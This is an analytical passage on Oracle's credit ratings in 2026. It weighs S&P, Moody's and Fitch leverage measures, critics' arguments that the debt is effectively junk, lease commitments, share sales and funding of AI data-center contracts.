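PPC Land says Oracle must generate positive free cash flow by fiscal 2029, while Koharki says 2028. The later date is almost certainly right. S&P forecasts a deficit of about $25 billion in fiscal 2028, so a 2028 deadline would mean that it gave Oracle a stable outlook while expecting it to miss the deadline.

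S&P can act before 2029 if it loses confidence in Oracle's expected path. A fiscal 2028 deficit far above $25 billion could be enough, as could another large increase in Oracle's capital expenditure forecast without matching payments from customers.

Oracle has little room under the leverage test. Chang expects leverage to peak at 4.4 during fiscal 2027 and 2028. If EBITDA were just over 2% below S&P's forecast and debt were as expected, the peak would be 4.5. S&P had just raised its capital expenditure forecast for a single year by more than half, so a 2% error in its EBITDA forecast would not be unusual. Oracle's main protection is the word "sustain" in the test, because S&P could excuse a brief breach if it expected leverage to fall soon afterward.

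S&P called an upgrade unlikely in the next two years. It would want to see consistently positive cash flow, with leverage moving toward the mid-3s and staying there.

### Whether S&P loosened its limit

Dubitsky's report that S&P relaxed its downgrade trigger before the July 2026 cut fits the published numbers. In July 2025, S&P said it could downgrade Oracle from BBB if leverage stayed above 3.5 over the next two years with no clear path to improvement. By July 2026, the limit for the same rating was 4.

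Oracle lost its BBB rating despite the looser limit, because S&P's forecasts were above 4 as well. The looser limit may have delayed the downgrade, though, and it could matter more now. The move from 4 to 4.5 in July 2026 was not a loosening in the same sense, since a lower rating normally comes with a higher limit. But if S&P had left the BBB limit at 3.5 and set the BBB- limit half a point higher, Oracle would now lose its investment grade at 4, and S&P's own forecast of 4.4 would imply a downgrade to junk.

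The better argument for raising the limit is that Oracle takes on debt during construction, before the earnings arrive. A higher limit can also be justified when a company becomes more profitable or its earnings more reliable, but S&P said it had come to see Oracle's business as riskier. For an upgrade, S&P requires leverage in the mid-3s, roughly what it originally required for BBB, which suggests that it does not regard the limit of 4 as permanent.

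### A stable outlook after a downgrade

A rating can have a stable outlook despite a poor forecast if it already reflects that forecast. S&P expected large deficits and leverage above 4 for two years and lowered Oracle's rating to a level where it would accept them, so it had no reason to signal another cut. In its announcement, S&P predicted "consistent improvements toward profitability as capacity comes online and business scales" (quoted in Wisconsin Watch, 2026).

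Moody's rates Oracle higher than S&P does but has a negative outlook. The two agencies' views may be closer than their ratings suggest, because S&P has already acted on risks that Moody's is still warning about. But an outlook covers only what an agency thinks is likely, and 4.4 is so close to 4.5 that S&P could return to a negative outlook after one bad set of results.

The November fundraising was consistent with this forecast. S&P had said in July that it expected Oracle to cover its deficits with both debt and equity, and the company sold $10 billion of each. If S&P still subtracts cash from debt, as it did in 2022, the new bonds will raise its measure of Oracle's leverage only as Oracle spends the money.

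### How much Oracle's commitment should count

The outlook is stable partly because S&P believes, as it said in July, that Oracle is "firmly committed" to an investment-grade rating. S&P expects Oracle to sell more shares after 2026 if its finances weaken enough to threaten the rating.

S&P Global Ratings used to trust Oracle's intentions less than it does now. In 2022 it had doubts about the company's financial policy and did not trust it to keep its debt low, but still thought Oracle would probably stay investment grade.

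S&P cited the preferred stock and the planned $20 billion of common stock as signs of a more conservative policy. Selling shares is better evidence that Oracle intends to stay investment grade than a promise to do so, because it is expensive for existing shareholders, including the executives who decide on it. S&P also gave Oracle credit for requiring prepayments in recent contracts, which brings in customers' money closer to the time when Oracle has to spend it.

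These choices can make a difference when the shortfall is moderate. If EBITDA were $50 billion, selling $10 billion of shares instead of bonds would lower leverage by 0.2, twice the gap between S&P's forecast peak and its limit. Oracle could also sign fewer contracts or cut its dividend. S&P can therefore sensibly assume that Oracle would respond if leverage rose slightly above 4.5.

The commitment should count for much less if OpenAI stopped paying. Oracle cannot make OpenAI pay, and the news would probably drive down Oracle's share price, so Oracle would have to sell more shares to raise each billion dollars. Another share sale of $10 billion or $20 billion would help Oracle through a difficult year, but it would be small next to S&P's $260 billion lease figure and could not replace the customer that those data centers were mostly built to serve.

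## The case that Oracle's debt is already junk

Three critics of Oracle's investment-grade ratings argue from different evidence. Kevin Koharki, an accounting professor at Purdue University, finds S&P's forecasts inconsistent. Rod Dubitsky, who writes a newsletter on credit, thinks Oracle's real debt is far larger than its reported debt. Jeffrey Gundlach, who founded the investment firm DoubleLine, points to the price of Oracle's bonds. Most of the dispute is about whether Oracle's debt should include $288 billion of leases that it has signed but that have not yet begun. Including them raises the debt from roughly 4 to 5 times Oracle's EBITDA to more than 10 times.

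### Gundlach on bond prices

Gundlach told CNBC after the Federal Reserve's meeting in late October 2026 that Oracle issued debt at BBB- and the market priced it like a single-B company, according to 董 in *新债王：美联储“瞄瞄瞄、就是不开枪*. Single-B covers the grades B+, B and B-, which are four to six notches below BBB-. He made a similar complaint about SpaceX and compared the situation to 2006 and 2007, when the ABX, an index tied to subprime mortgage bonds, fell as investors lost confidence in the bonds' BBB ratings.

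His description of Oracle is a little imprecise. Oracle's last bond sale before the interview was in February, when S&P still rated the company BBB and investors placed record orders. His remark describes the bonds' later trading price better than their original sale.

A bond's price can be low because investors fear a default or because they expect a large supply of new bonds and want a discount for holding the old ones. DoubleLine's *Gundlach Unlocked* (2026) noted in September that spreads on AI-related corporate bonds were widening sharply while the broader market stayed calm. That rules out a general sell-off as the cause, but not oversupply. Gundlach described AI companies' appetite for borrowing as insatiable, according to 龙 in *新债王”：清算时刻必将到来*, and had by then sold all his AI investments.

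In December 2025, Jordan Chalfin and Michael Pugh, analysts at CreditSights, said Oracle's debt was trading "firmly" in high-yield, or junk, territory, but they still saw an attractive long-term opportunity, according to Wealth Professional's *Oracle’s race to power OpenAI puts its own credit on the line*.

The subprime comparison is also inexact. A BBB subprime bond was a thin slice of a pool of mortgages, so fairly small losses on the pool could wipe it out. Oracle's software earnings give its bondholders more protection. Gundlach's argument does show that many investors have stopped trusting the agencies' forecasts, but not whether the investors or the agencies are wrong.

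### Koharki on S&P's forecasts

Koharki reports that S&P's forecasts show Oracle's revenue rising 239% between 2022 and 2028 and its debt rising 412%, but its interest costs rising only 271%. He argues that this would require Oracle's interest rates to drop substantially, which makes no sense for a company whose finances are getting worse.

His arithmetic is right. Debt would be 5.12 times its 2022 level and interest 3.71 times, so the average interest rate would fall by about 28%. If Oracle paid an average of 4% in 2022, it would pay 2.9% in 2028, and the debt it added in between would need an average rate of only about 2.6%. The two-year US Treasury yield was 4.75% in late October 2026, according to 董, and Oracle has to pay more than the government to borrow.

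Oracle's older bonds, many of which it sold when interest rates were low, do not explain the gap. They hold down the average rate, but Oracle already had most of them in 2022, so Koharki's starting figure also includes their low rates. Adding debt at higher rates can only raise the average from there.

Capitalized interest is a better explanation. When a company borrows to build something, accounting rules let it add the interest during construction to the cost of the asset instead of reporting it as an expense right away. If Oracle paid $10 billion of interest in 2028 and capitalized $2.8 billion of it, its reported interest would be $7.2 billion, which alone would produce Koharki's gap. But Oracle leases many of its buildings and can put chips to use soon after they arrive, so it probably capitalizes a smaller share.

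The two percentages may also cover different things. S&P subtracted cash from debt when it rated Oracle in 2022. A company with $80 billion of debt and $20 billion of cash has net debt of $60 billion. If its debt grows to $320 billion and its cash stays the same, its net debt rises 400%, to $300 billion. Its interest bill rises only 300% at an unchanged rate, because it pays interest on all its debt. Leases can have a similar effect if S&P adds them to debt while Oracle records their cost as rent.

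Koharki therefore raises a good question for S&P but does not prove that it made an error. If S&P did forecast too little interest, correcting the mistake would raise its 2028 interest forecast by up to 38%. This would affect free cash flow more than leverage, because EBITDA is measured before interest and leverage would change only as Oracle borrowed to pay the difference.

Another of Koharki's figures supports S&P's rating. He says cash flow before capital expenditure should rise by 400% to 450%, about as fast as debt, so relative to that cash flow Oracle's debt would be no heavier in 2028 than in 2022, when S&P rated it BBB. But he says free cash flow will be 32% lower in 2028 than in 2022, after several negative years. S&P's forecast, as reported by BondbloX, is worse, with a deficit of about $25 billion in fiscal 2028.

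This is the stronger part of Koharki's case, because S&P's rating depends on Oracle's spending falling in years that he says the agency finds hard to predict.

### Dubitsky on the balance sheet

In December 2025 Dubitsky warned that Oracle could become the largest fallen angel in history, a fallen angel being a borrower that drops from investment grade to junk. S&P's July downgrade took Oracle a step closer to that. In November 2026 he wrote that Oracle's ratings were six notches too high (six notches below BBB- is B-) and belonged in single-B or the next category down, CCC.

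Dubitsky puts Oracle's real leverage at 9.3 and says an investment-grade rating requires 3. In addition to $135 billion of debt, he points to $300 billion of binding leases and equipment contracts. He estimates that about $515 billion is at risk in total, of which bondholders hold $135 billion.

He also calculates that if customers paid only 75% of what they promised, the AI program would fall about $172 billion short. If they paid 25%, the shortfall would be about $514 billion. Each percentage point of unpaid revenue therefore adds about $6.8 billion to the shortfall. If the same relationship holds above 75%, the program would roughly break even if customers paid in full.

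That result partly supports Dubitsky, because a program that only breaks even when everything goes well gives creditors no cushion. But it also means his case for deep junk depends both on customers failing to pay and on how one counts the debt. If customers did fail to pay, the shortfall might grow more slowly than his figures imply, since Oracle could stop buying chips for the unpaid capacity and look for other tenants.

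### What Oracle owes and how the agencies count it

Oracle reported $129.5 billion of debt in bonds and loans at the end of May 2026. All three agencies count this debt, but they don't all subtract the company's cash from it. If S&P still subtracts cash, that would explain most of the difference between the reported ratio of 4.3 and the 3.6 that Euronext attributes to S&P. Adding the leases that have already begun and subtracting $37 billion of cash gives a ratio of about 3.5.

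Subtracting cash from debt makes a big difference to Oracle's measured leverage. *Oracle* (Chalfin and Pugh, 2025) put net leverage, which subtracts cash, at 2.8 in December 2025, although Moody's had put its own measure above 4 that July. Subtracting cash makes sense when a company could use it to repay debt, but Oracle plans to spend its cash on data centers. S&P's forecast deficit of nearly $42 billion for fiscal 2027 is larger than Oracle's entire $37 billion in cash.

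Wealth Professional reported that Oracle owed more than $124 billion at the end of November 2025, including operating leases. Oracle had $93 billion of debt in July and added $18 billion in September, for a total of $111 billion, which leaves about $13 billion for leases that have begun. This lease figure is rough, and it has probably grown as more data centers have opened.

Agencies normally add these leases to debt because a tenant must keep paying rent, much as a borrower must keep paying interest. Fitch's leverage limit is half a point higher when leverage includes rents, which is close to the 0.4 points that $13 billion of leases adds to Oracle's ratio.

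At the end of August 2026, Oracle had $288 billion in commitments for leases that had not begun, up from $100 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap* (2026). The figure had already reached $248 billion by the end of November 2025, a single-quarter jump that Chalfin and Pugh called a "bombshell", Wealth Professional reported.

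Under accounting rules, a lease begins when the landlord makes the building available. Until then, Oracle discloses the commitment but keeps it off its balance sheet. The rating agencies' leverage figures evidently leave most of it out too. S&P lists these leases as a risk, and Moody's has said only that it might count some leases of this kind as debt. Fitch's allowance for rents is far too small to cover them.

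In July, S&P counted $13 billion of Oracle's purchase commitments, which it treated as a risk but did not add to its leverage figure. Subtracting the leases from Dubitsky's $300 billion total for leases and equipment contracts leaves about $12 billion for equipment. In December 2025, Chalfin and Pugh also found $10 billion of commitments to buy cloud capacity, and were surprised that Oracle might be renting computing power from another provider.

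Moody's includes chips in its $500 billion estimate of what the AI program could cost, and Fitch compares near-term spending with the cash Oracle has available. Both methods account for future purchases without treating them as debt. That is reasonable because a company gets something it can use when it pays for electricity or chips, but the commitment is still a financial burden if the company no longer needs what it agreed to buy.

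Oracle's operating cash flow for the quarter to August 31 included $11.4 billion in customer prepayments, EconoTimes reports. That was nearly half of the total. Capital expenditure was $28.5 billion, $5.4 billion more than operating cash flow. Without the prepayments, the gap would have been $16.8 billion.

Dubitsky objects that Oracle itself accounts for the prepayments as a loan, so they should not be in operating cash flow. S&P counts them in Oracle's favor. Press accounts of the Moody's and Fitch decisions don't suggest that either agency adds prepayments to debt.

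Oracle does not have to repay a prepayment in cash as long as it delivers the computing power, so the money is safer for Oracle than a bank loan. But Oracle receives no new cash when it later delivers that computing power and records the revenue. Large prepayments today therefore reduce future cash flow relative to revenue.

CreditSights' *Oracle Client FAQs* lists leasing chips and getting financing from suppliers among the ways Oracle might try to reduce its debt. If Oracle leased $20 billion of chips instead of selling bonds to buy them, its bond debt would be $20 billion lower, but it would still owe the lease payments. An agency that counted both bonds and leases as debt would see little improvement.

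### From 4.3 to 9.3 and beyond

The table below adds these items to Oracle's reported debt one at a time and divides each total by fiscal 2026 EBITDA of about $30.1 billion, a figure derived from the reported ratio. The debt and purchase commitments date from the first half of 2026, the prepayments and future leases from August, and the existing leases from the November 2025 estimate.

The $288 billion needs an adjustment first, because Oracle will pay it over many years and a dollar due in 2040 is a much smaller burden than a dollar due now. If Oracle pays it in equal installments of about $17 billion a year over 17 years, the middle of its range of lease terms, the payments are worth about $165 billion today at an interest rate of 7%. That rate is roughly the late-October yield on long-term Treasuries, just over 5%, plus 2 percentage points for Oracle's extra risk.

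| Item added | Amount ($ billion) | Running total ($ billion) | Debt divided by EBITDA | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds and loans | 129.5 | 129.5 | 4.3 | Standard |
| Leases that have begun | 13 | 142.5 | 4.7 | Standard |
| Purchase commitments | 13 | 155.5 | 5.2 | Unusual; agencies treat them as future spending |
| One quarter's customer prepayments | 11.4 | 166.9 | 5.5 | Contested |
| Part of the leases that have not begun | 113 | 279.9 | 9.3 | Contested; amount chosen to match Dubitsky's ratio |
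| The rest of those leases at today's value | 52 | 331.9 | 11.0 | Contested |
| The rest of the payments, undiscounted | 123 | 454.9 | 15.1 | Overstates the burden |

The first two steps bring Oracle's ratio to 4.7, and hardly any analyst would object to them. An analyst who counts leases as debt should also add the rent back to earnings, which would lower the ratio a little. The next two steps are debatable but don't change the result much. Oracle also sold $10 billion of bonds in November, which would add 0.3.

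Any ratio above 5.5 comes from counting leases that have not begun. Reaching Dubitsky's 9.3 requires counting about $113 billion, or two-fifths, of them. Because his ratio is lower than the total of all the obligations he mentions would produce, he must either give future payments less than full weight or use higher earnings than fiscal 2026's. On the table's assumptions, 9.3 is not extreme for someone who thinks these leases are debt.

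### Leases without their earnings

The main objection to Dubitsky's figure is that it counts the future cost of the data centers but only Oracle's earnings from before they open. Oracle signed the leases to serve particular customers, but the $30.1 billion includes none of their payments for the unopened data centers. A ratio that includes a project's costs but not its revenue will look terrible for almost any large project, even one that turns out well.

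Dubitsky replies that Oracle has to pay its rent whatever its customers do, while its revenue is uncertain. He suggests that the customers' contracts may include exit clauses that Oracle's leases lack. He also reports that only one of five flagship campuses was running in November, with about 8% of the planned capacity.

If all the leases had begun but customers paid nothing and Oracle found no other tenants, the $17 billion of annual rent would reduce EBITDA from about $30 billion to $13 billion. Oracle's existing bonds and loans would then be 9.8 times EBITDA, even with no leases counted as debt. So Dubitsky's figure of 9.3 is a fair description of how Oracle's finances could look if the AI business failed completely.

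If customers instead pay just enough to cover the rent and other running costs, earnings before rent would rise to about $47 billion. Bonds, loans and all leases would come to about $308 billion, or 6.5 times those earnings. That is still far too high for an investment-grade company, so the data centers have to earn a substantial profit for Oracle to keep its rating.

Fitch's forecasts imply that Oracle's EBITDA will reach $99 billion in fiscal 2029. Even if it does, and Oracle has $300 billion of debt and about $178 billion of leases, it would owe 4.1 times its earnings before rent, slightly above Fitch's limit of 4 with rents included. If the EBITDA margin were 45% instead of 55%, the ratio would be 4.9.

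An earlier note, *Oracle* by Chalfin and Pugh (2025), agreed broadly with Fitch and expected gross leverage to peak and then improve as revenue grew and spending returned to normal. But CreditSights then projected capital expenditure of $80 billion in fiscal 2028, and Oracle now expects to spend more than that in fiscal 2027, at least before customers repay part of it.

The agencies are right to leave most of the unopened data centers out of today's ratio, since it also excludes their future earnings. But their forecasts then have to include both the leases and the earnings, and give real weight to the possibility that Oracle will owe the lease payments without getting the earnings. An agency that leaves the leases out of its ratio and treats the customers' contracts as nearly certain is counting the project's expected earnings but not its obligations.

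### Whether the evidence supports six notches

Dubitsky's comparison of 9.3 with a limit of 3 is unfair to Oracle. S&P allows leverage of up to 4.5 at BBB-, and it set that limit for a measure that leaves out most future leases. If the agencies counted those leases for every company, they would need to raise their limits to avoid downgrading companies whose finances had not changed.

Counting leases as debt would change Oracle's ratio of debt to EBITDA, but Oracle would still look worse than its rivals. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have so little debt relative to EBITDA that they could take on large leases and remain well below Oracle.

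The limit also depends on how reliable a company's earnings are, and the critics have a good point about Oracle's. Figures in its *Form 10-K* (2026) imply that cloud infrastructure grew from about 13% of revenue in fiscal 2024 to 27% in fiscal 2026. The other 73% still came from software, applications, hardware and services, most of which long predate the AI contracts. A B- rating seems too harsh for Oracle today, but these older businesses will make up a smaller share of the company each year.

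Oracle's S&P rating is fragile even without Dubitsky's full adjustment. Debt plus existing leases, minus $37 billion of cash, comes to about $105 billion. S&P's limit of 4.5 times EBITDA would allow about $135 billion, based on fiscal 2026 EBITDA. If S&P counted $30 billion of future leases, about a tenth of the total, but no earnings from them, Oracle would reach the limit for a cut to junk.

This supports a rating near the border between investment grade and junk, and a reasonable analyst could put Oracle on either side of it. Six notches is harder to justify because it requires treating a large part of the leases as debt while giving little credit for the revenue they should produce, which amounts to predicting that the AI business will mostly fail.

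Part of the accounting dispute will end over the next few years as the leases begin and Oracle records them on its balance sheet, where the rating agencies will have to count them.

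## How far selling shares protects the rating

When Oracle sells shares to fund construction, it never has to repay the money. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data center and its only tenant fails, leaving a building and chips worth $6 billion. If the company borrowed the whole cost, its creditors depend on its other businesses for the remaining $4 billion. If it borrowed half and sold shares for the other half, the data center still covers the $5 billion of debt, and shareholders bear the loss.

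Barclays analysts wrote that the extra equity in Oracle's February plan would reduce the company's need to borrow, strengthen its balance sheet and probably calm the debt markets, according to Singh (2026), in *Oracle shares gain as $50 billion raise eases data-center funding fears*. Guggenheim's analysts saw the plan as a clear message to bond investors and the rating agencies. Jefferies was less enthusiastic. It said the plan "buys time" and did not expect Oracle to have positive free cash flow until fiscal 2029.

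Markets Media Europe quotes Morgan Stanley's analysts saying that Oracle acted earlier than they expected. They had thought it would keep share sales in reserve until a fall to junk looked more likely. Acting early helps because a company that waits until its rating is in danger will probably have to sell its shares cheaply.

### The preferred stock

Oracle first sold $5 billion of mandatory convertible preferred stock, in 100 million units of $50 each. The stock pays a 6.5% dividend, or $325 million a year. Oracle (2026) said in its filing that it could pay this dividend in cash, common shares or both. If Oracle skips a payment, the unpaid amount accumulates, and with some exceptions Oracle cannot pay dividends on its common stock or buy back shares until it has paid that amount. By contrast, missing an interest payment on a bond can put a company in default.

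Holders must eventually exchange their preferred stock for common shares. IFR reports that Oracle set a conversion premium of 25% over its closing share price of $160.06, which makes the upper conversion price about $200. Securities of this kind usually convert after about three years, which would be early 2029. On the standard terms, the number of common shares Oracle has to issue depends on its share price at the time:

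| Oracle's share price at conversion | Common shares for each $50 unit | Total new shares | Value to the holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| $160.06 or less | 0.312 | 31.2 million | $50 or less |
| Between $160.06 and about $200 | Enough to be worth $50 | 25.0 to 31.2 million | $50 |
| About $200 or more | 0.250 | 25.0 million | $50 or more |

Holders of the $50 units bear any fall in Oracle's share price below $160.06. If the shares were worth $100 at conversion, each unit would become common stock worth about $31.

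Rating agencies give a hybrid security equity credit according to how much it behaves like common stock when a company is in trouble. They often treat mandatory convertibles entirely as equity because the company never has to repay them in cash. In July, S&P cited Oracle's preferred stock as one reason for its lower leverage forecast, so it evidently gives at least some credit. The exact share makes little difference, since counting only half the stock as equity would add $2.5 billion to Oracle's debt, less than 0.1 times its fiscal 2026 EBITDA of about $30 billion.

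Bankers on the deal told IFR that Oracle could have sold more. It left out the usual option to increase the sale by 15%, which in hindsight was probably a mistake. Raising another $5 billion on the same terms would have required issuing at most 31 million shares, whereas Oracle had to issue 43 million to raise each $5 billion in November. The preferred stock pays a higher dividend, but over three years that would have offset only about half of the difference.

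### The at-the-market program

In an at-the-market program, a company sells shares at the market price, less a commission, and can slow or stop sales if the price drops. It avoids the discount that investors demand for buying a large block at once, but it does not know in advance what price it will get for each share.

Oracle could have started selling common shares in February but seems to have waited until June. It reported $5 billion of equity financing for fiscal 2026, which ended in May, and the preferred stock accounts for all of it. Oracle then completed the whole share-sale program in the quarter to August.

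Oracle's common share count rose from 2.880 billion on June 12 to 3.024 billion on August 31, up about 143 million, or 5%. If nearly all of these shares came from the program, Oracle received an average of about $140 a share. This is a rough estimate because Oracle also issues shares to employees and may have sold some in early June. The stock ended the week of the February announcement at $136.48, so the delay in selling probably made little difference to the price Oracle received.

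New common shares are cheap to service. At Oracle's annual dividend of $2 a share, dividends on 143 million shares cost about $287 million a year, or 1.4% of the money raised, whereas the bonds Oracle sold in November pay at least 7%.

### What $25 billion does to leverage

Raising $25 billion as equity instead of debt lowers Oracle's ratio of debt to EBITDA by about 0.8, based on fiscal 2026 EBITDA of about $30 billion. Oracle had $125.3 billion of borrowings when it met investors in October, or 4.2 times that EBITDA. Borrowing another $25 billion would have raised the ratio to 5.0.

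Selling shares lowers Oracle's ratio of debt to EBITDA by less if an agency uses a more generous measure of earnings. Oracle's adjusted operating income, which leaves out costs such as stock compensation, was $28.9 billion in fiscal 2026 after depreciation. If depreciation were $7 billion, adding it back would give adjusted EBITDA of about $36 billion, and the ratio would fall by 0.7. The reduction also shrinks as Oracle grows. At fiscal 2026's margin, the $90 billion of revenue that Oracle forecasts for fiscal 2027 would produce EBITDA of about $40 billion, and the ratio would fall by 0.6.

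S&P expects Oracle's leverage to peak at 4.4 and could cut the rating to junk if it stays above 4.5. That forecast includes the $25 billion of equity. If Oracle had borrowed the money instead, the forecast peak would have been 0.6 higher, at about 5.0, so on S&P's numbers the share sales are keeping Oracle out of junk. They were too small to save the BBB rating, which had a limit of 4. Oracle would have needed to replace roughly another $16 billion of debt with equity to get under that limit.

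The $25 billion of equity covers less of Oracle's expected cash deficit than it seemed to in February. Analysts then expected a deficit of $21.4 billion for fiscal 2027, according to IFR, so the equity would have covered all of it. In July S&P forecast a deficit of nearly $42 billion, and the equity would cover about 60% of that. Borrowing $42 billion would raise leverage by 1.4 times fiscal 2026 EBITDA, much more than the equity lowers it.

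Selling shares also does little about Oracle's leases, which will count as debt once they begin, even if Oracle buys all its chips with money from shareholders. S&P's debt-to-EBITDA ratio of 3.6 in May implies about $108 billion of adjusted debt if EBITDA was $30 billion. A ratio of 4.4 with EBITDA of $40 billion implies $176 billion, or $68 billion more. The forecast deficit plus about $6 billion of dividends, minus the $20 billion of common stock, accounts for only $28 billion of the increase. Much of the rest probably comes from leases that are due to begin.

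### Oracle's funding statements and what followed

When Oracle signed more than $30 billion of new AI contracts over the summer, it said their structure meant they would not affect its plan to raise about $40 billion in fiscal 2027.

Oracle then said at its investor day in Las Vegas on October 28 that it would raise no more than $20 billion of new money through fiscal 2030, split evenly between shares and debt (Ehsan, 2026, *Oracle Just Promised $30 Billion in Free Cash Flow*). The cap excludes refinancing, so Oracle can still replace old bonds as they come due. Chief financial officer Hilary Maxson called the $20 billion "the final amount needed to fund the remainder of this cycle". Oracle's shares rose 10.7% that day, to $144.54.

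Three trading days later, Oracle sold the full amount allowed under the cap, which shareholders had welcomed as a limit. It priced 86.2 million shares at $116 each, 11.2% below the last close before the launch, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026). It expected to receive about $9.9 billion after fees. The stock closed that day at $119.22, 17.5% below its October 28 close, according to Ehsan's *5 Days After Promising to Limit Fundraising, Oracle Hit the Limit* (2026).

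| Date in 2026 | What Oracle said | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| February 1 | Expected to raise $45 billion to $50 billion in the calendar year, about half as equity | Raised $50 billion by August and $20 billion more in November, half of the total as equity |
| February 1 | Expected no further bond sales in the calendar year after the first | Sold $25 billion of bonds in February and $10 billion in November |
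| June 10 | Expected to raise about $40 billion in fiscal 2027 | Raised $40 billion by early November |
| June 10 | Expected no additional debt in calendar 2026 | Sold $10 billion of bonds in November |
| October 28 | Would raise at most $20 billion more through fiscal 2030, excluding refinancing | Used the whole amount on November 2 |

When Oracle sold bonds in November, it departed from two of its forecasts but broke no firm promise. The new commercial opportunities it had warned about in February had arrived, and its contracted revenue grew by $111 billion between the end of February and the end of August. But Oracle repeated its forecast in June, when it already knew about most of that growth and had raised its spending plans. New business is therefore a weak explanation for why it borrowed two months early. It may have wanted to borrow while investors were willing to lend.

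If so, the timing was good for Oracle. Its shares closed at $101.19 on November 20, during a sharp fall in technology stocks, according to 金融界's *AI融资压力缓解的信号! 甲骨文重磅官宣OpenAI大单履约资金落实，盘后股价强劲反弹* (2026). Investors who had bought at $116 were down 13% in less than three weeks.

The rating agencies have less reason to complain than the investors who bought Oracle's bonds in February. A rating depends more on how much of the money comes from shareholders, and Oracle kept to its plan on that. Its record suggests that its statements about the mix of debt and equity are more reliable than its statements about how much it will raise or when.

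Oracle also told investors in October that it aims for net debt below 3.5 times adjusted EBITDA in fiscal 2029. The February plan had no leverage target. Oracle has about $135 billion of bonds and loans after the November sale, only 1.4 times the $99 billion of EBITDA that Fitch's forecasts imply for fiscal 2029. The target would be easy to meet if it covered only that debt, so Oracle is presumably either including leases or leaving room for much lower earnings.

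### Selling shares at a lower price

Selling $10 billion of shares gives creditors the same protection at any share price, but it dilutes existing shareholders more when the price is low. Oracle's stock reached a record of about $345 on September 10, 2025. By the time of the February plan, it had lost about half its value, or roughly $460 billion, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Oracle to Raise Up to $50 Billion in 2026*.

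| Date | Share price | Shares needed to raise $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 peak | About $345 | 29 million |
| February 2, 2026 | $160.06 | 62 million |
| November 2, 2026 sale | $116 | 86 million |
| November 20, 2026 | $101.19 | 99 million |

At the November 20 share price, Oracle was worth about $315 billion, more than twice what it owed in bonds and loans. Selling another $10 billion of shares would have diluted existing shareholders by about 3%, compared with 1% at the peak price. That is painful but affordable, so the lower share price has not yet stopped Oracle from selling shares to defend its rating.

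How much equity Oracle might need to raise depends on how far EBITDA falls short. Suppose S&P expects EBITDA of $40 billion and leverage of 4.4, or $176 billion of adjusted debt. If EBITDA came in 10% lower, Oracle would need about $14 billion of equity to bring leverage back to 4.5. At $101 a share, it would have to issue about 139 million shares, or 4.5% of the total. If EBITDA came in 25% lower, it would need $41 billion. The stock would probably have dropped too, and at $50 a share Oracle would have to issue 820 million shares, more than a quarter of the total. Shareholders could reasonably resist giving up that much of the company to keep a rating.

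Either sale would break the October cap. S&P's stable outlook rests partly on its belief that Oracle would sell more shares after 2026 if the rating were in danger, but Oracle has told shareholders that it has finished raising money until mid-2030. If earnings disappoint, Oracle may have to choose between its commitment to an investment-grade rating and its promise to shareholders. Fitch relies on the cap more directly. In November it said it did not expect Oracle to raise a material amount of further capital "over the rating horizon". An emergency share sale would reduce Oracle's leverage but contradict that forecast.

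Oracle agreed not to sell more stock for 60 days after the November sale, with some exceptions, so it could not sell much more before January.

Oracle could also suspend its common dividend, which costs about $6.2 billion a year. A one-year suspension would save as much cash as selling 61 million shares at the November 20 price would raise, without exceeding the cap. Oracle raised $30 billion from common shares in the first half of fiscal 2027, and a year of dividends will return about a fifth of that to shareholders. A company that put its rating first would probably cut the dividend before selling more stock at a low price, although a cut could push the price down further.

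### Vendor financing and customers' chips

On S&P's July forecasts, the money Oracle has raised won't last until the end of fiscal 2028. Its cash at the end of August plus the November money came to about $57 billion. The deficits S&P forecasts from September 2026 to May 2028, plus dividends, come to about $73 billion. Oracle would therefore be about $16 billion short, even if it refinanced every bond that came due.

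Oracle expects its own cash flow to turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028, earlier than S&P's forecast suggests. It also expects help from vendor financing, prepayments and hardware that customers supply. EconoTimes describes the October cap as a limit on new financing from the capital markets, so none of these count toward it, and Oracle can take on more obligations without breaking its promise.

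Suppose a customer needs $20 billion of chips in a building that Oracle leases. These are three ways to pay for them:

- **Bonds:** Oracle borrows $20 billion and buys the chips. If the customer fails, Oracle still owes the $20 billion and the rent, but it has used chips that it can offer to someone else.
- **Vendor financing:** The chip supplier lets Oracle pay over several years. Oracle owes about the same amount, only to a different creditor. The supplier may also want a claim on the chips, which would put it ahead of Oracle's bondholders if Oracle defaulted.
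- **Customer-supplied hardware:** The customer buys the chips and Oracle runs them. If the customer fails, Oracle owes only the rent. But it may have no chips to offer the next tenant, and it will probably have earned less from the contract in the meantime.

Ehsan argues that all these arrangements shift obligations onto Oracle's partners and leave Oracle more dependent on a few large AI buyers. That is true of customer-supplied hardware, which reduces Oracle's risk, although a customer could still run out of money before it buys the chips and leave Oracle with an empty building. Vendor financing, however, mostly delays Oracle's payments. The supplier takes on the risk that Oracle won't pay, but Oracle's other creditors are no safer than if it had sold bonds, and they could be worse off.

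Oracle's June figure of $75 billion combines customer-supplied hardware with prepayments. Oracle still owes computing power in return for the prepayments, so the total doesn't measure how much of the cost Oracle has avoided.

These arrangements already have a large effect on Oracle's spending. Babu and Nellis of Reuters report repayments of up to $25 billion for fiscal 2027, which would keep Oracle's net capital expenditure within the $70 billion limit reported in *Oracle's $40 Billion Financing Plan Signals Risk as Debt Costs Rise* (Ehsan, 2026). If Oracle had to find that $25 billion itself, the extra spending would cancel out the $25 billion of equity in the February plan.

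Vendor financing, like leasing chips, doesn't give Oracle lower leverage than selling bonds if a rating agency counts it as debt. The payment terms matter because a bill due in four years is a loan, unlike an ordinary bill due in 60 days.

On November 20, Oracle said it had secured all the money it needed to fulfill its OpenAI contract and that its vendor financing was in place. It called itself the first of the largest cloud companies to be "fully funded for this investment cycle", but did not say how much its vendors were providing or when it would have to pay them. It described its continuing talks with vendors as "additional options", so it could still take on more vendor credit without exceeding the cap.

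## Whether the AI contracts will bring in cash in time

At the end of August 2026, Oracle had $664 billion of contracted revenue, more than seven times the revenue it expects for fiscal 2027. Nearly half of that backlog depends on OpenAI, which is losing money but can probably pay Oracle until about the middle of 2028 from money it already has. Its ability to pay after that is in doubt. Most of the surplus cash should arrive in fiscal 2029 or later, and Oracle needs it to reduce its leverage.

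### The cash cycle of one contract

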